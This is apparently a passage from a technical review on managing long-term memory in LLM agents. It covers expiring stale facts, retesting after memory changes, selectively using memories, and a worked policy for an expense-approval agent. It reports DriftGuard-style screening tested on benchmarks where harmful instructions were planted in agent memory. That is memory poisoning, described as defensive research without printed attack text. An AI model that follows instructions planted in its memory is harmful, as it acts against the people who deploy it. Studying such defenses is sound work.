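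Automatic removal can discard the wrong record. In Mullick and Tüzün's second benchmark, turning off all the rules for expiring and replacing facts raised the score from 131 correct answers to 135. The difference came from questions about updated facts. In 10 of the 12 cases where the two setups gave different results, the system had treated two separate facts as versions of the same one and hidden the current value.

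Checking a record before deleting it is therefore worthwhile. Selective checks greatly improved success in ERRAND's simulated worlds, and an unaltered log would let the harness restore a record it had removed by mistake. But very little research has examined recovery from such mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state, of which 269 dealt with retrieval, 200 with writing, 66 with forgetting and only 27 with undoing changes. None reported how often an agent recovered from corrupted memory or what the recovery required. The researchers call these counts scoping estimates, not a census, though they had searched specifically for work on deletion and recovery.

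### Retest on tasks that never enter memory

A developer can run a fixed-probe test, which uses original tasks with known answers, before and after each change to the memory. No experiment has shown that regular retesting prevents drift, but retesting can reveal a harmful change before the agent uses it on real work.

*AgenticSTS* applies this idea to new skills on a small scale. When a lost fight leads to a new piece of advice, software tests the advice on three samples and normally saves it only if it helps in at least two and harms none.

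Changing the model is another reason to retest. The researchers gave two other models skills and summaries from games played by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from five games, so these changes are uncertain, but a memory that helps one model may not help another.

### Decide whether to use a memory

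A harness can also leave a doubtful record in the store and withhold it from the prompt. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeCouncil*, tested a way to make that choice when facts change without notice and the agent learns only later whether its answer was right. For each past question, the system compares the answer with memory to the answer without it:

d = u(with memory) − u(without memory)

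where u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A local rule uses a record only if d was positive the last time that fact came up. A global rule uses any record if the sum of d over the last 32 questions, on all facts, is positive. RegimeCouncil follows the local rule unless the global one would have done better over the last eight questions.

In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 48.9% of questions correctly without memory and 76.7% when it always used memory. With RegimeCouncil, which uses memory selectively, it answered 78.4% correctly, and the number of times memory did harm fell from 23 to 8. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from having memory at all, and using it selectively mainly reduced harm.

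RegimeCouncil beat the better of its two rules in all 30 main settings, usually by only a few points over a whole stream of questions. A simpler method, which used the global rule only when the local one had no evidence, was slightly more accurate on average (72.4% against 71.6%) but did much worse when many facts went out of date together.

The method also depends on quick feedback. In a test with 16 facts, it beat the better rule by 5.8 points on the questions where the two rules disagreed, but it fell 24.4 points behind when feedback took 96 questions to arrive. A variant that relied more on the global rule kept its advantage. Updating the store quickly worked better than any of these methods, and always using memory gave 93.0% accuracy when the harness refreshed each fact before it came up again. The expense agent rarely learns that an approval was wrong, so its developer would do better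 to keep the stored rules current.

### Screen each memory before use

In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a screen for harmful memories that doesn't need feedback while the agent works. To train it, they returned an agent to the moment before an action, rewrote one of its retrieved memories to remove any suspect instruction, and let the agent continue. If the agent then acted differently, stopped breaking a rule or completed a task it had failed, they labelled the original memory as harmful. They repeated each comparison three times and took the majority result.

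A small model learned to predict these labels from the task, the history so far and the memories. When it flags a memory the agent is using, a larger model rewrites that memory and the agent continues. This added about 1.5 seconds per task.

On three benchmarks with explicit harmful instructions planted in memory, the screen raised task success from 47.7% to 77.3%, from 49.0% to 55.7% and from 52.3% to 61.8%. When set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless memories, it caught 55% to 73% of the harmful ones for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. But harmful memories were rare, so only about 19% to 46% of the flags would have been correct. When Pan and colleagues made the screen so sensitive that it rewrote nearly every memory, task success fell sharply.

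All the harmful memories in these tests were planted deliberately, so the results provide little evidence about habits an agent develops through ordinary work. Changing one memory at a time may also miss such habits. If the expense agent has five lenient approvals in its context, removing any one of them leaves four, and the agent will probably still approve the claim. The training method would then label all five as harmless.

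### A policy for the expense agent

The expense agent needs current rules, some examples for borderline cases and a way to spot duplicate receipts. One store doesn't have to provide all three.

| What the company keeps | Rule | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and later messages from finance | Show them word for word in every prompt, and ask finance monthly whether they still apply | Good for protecting rules; only simulations for rechecking |
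| A manager's decisions on doubtful claims | Keep the newest 50 and show the five most similar | Good for storing checked answers; one benchmark suggests a cap of 50 costs little |
| The agent's own decisions | Log them and search the log for duplicate receipts, but never show them as examples | Indirect, from evidence that agents copy their own errors |
| Temporary facts, such as who is covering for a manager | Give each an end date | Mixed |
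| Expired or replaced records | Move them to an archive that people can search | Very little |
| Changes to the model or memory | Test them first on 100 held-back claims | Can detect harm, but nobody has shown that it prevents drift |

The instructions send doubtful claims to a manager, so the manager's decisions provide checked examples without extra labelling. If one claim in ten goes to a manager, 50 decisions cover about 250 days, so the three old luggage claims would probably still be in memory when the fourth arrived. This also breaks the feedback loop, because the agent never reads its own approvals, provided that the manager decides without seeing what the agent would do.

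When finance raises the hotel limit to $180 on day 30, its message joins the protected rules, and the harness archives the manager's hotel decisions made under the old limit. If finance restores the $150 limit on day 45 and tells nobody, the agent learns of the change through the monthly question on day 60. It wrongly approves $170 rooms for 15 days, as it would under a 30-day TTL. But if finance had kept the $180 limit, the agent would have kept it too.

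The main drawback of a limit is that the agent has no examples of routine claims. If it handles them badly because of this, the harness could show the agent five of its own last 60 decisions alongside five of the manager's. In the copying model, this halves the weight of the agent's own decisions, from 0.9 to 0.45. If 80% of the manager's examples are approvals, a bias would halve in about 15 days instead of 100, and the standard deviation of the approval share would fall from 0.15 to 0.07.

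Testing on the 100 held-back claims can detect only fairly large changes. If a new memory turns five right answers into wrong ones and corrects none, the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.06), while six would be stronger evidence (p = 0.03). Rare types of claim need their own test cases, because a set that matched ordinary traffic might contain only one claim for a damaged suitcase.
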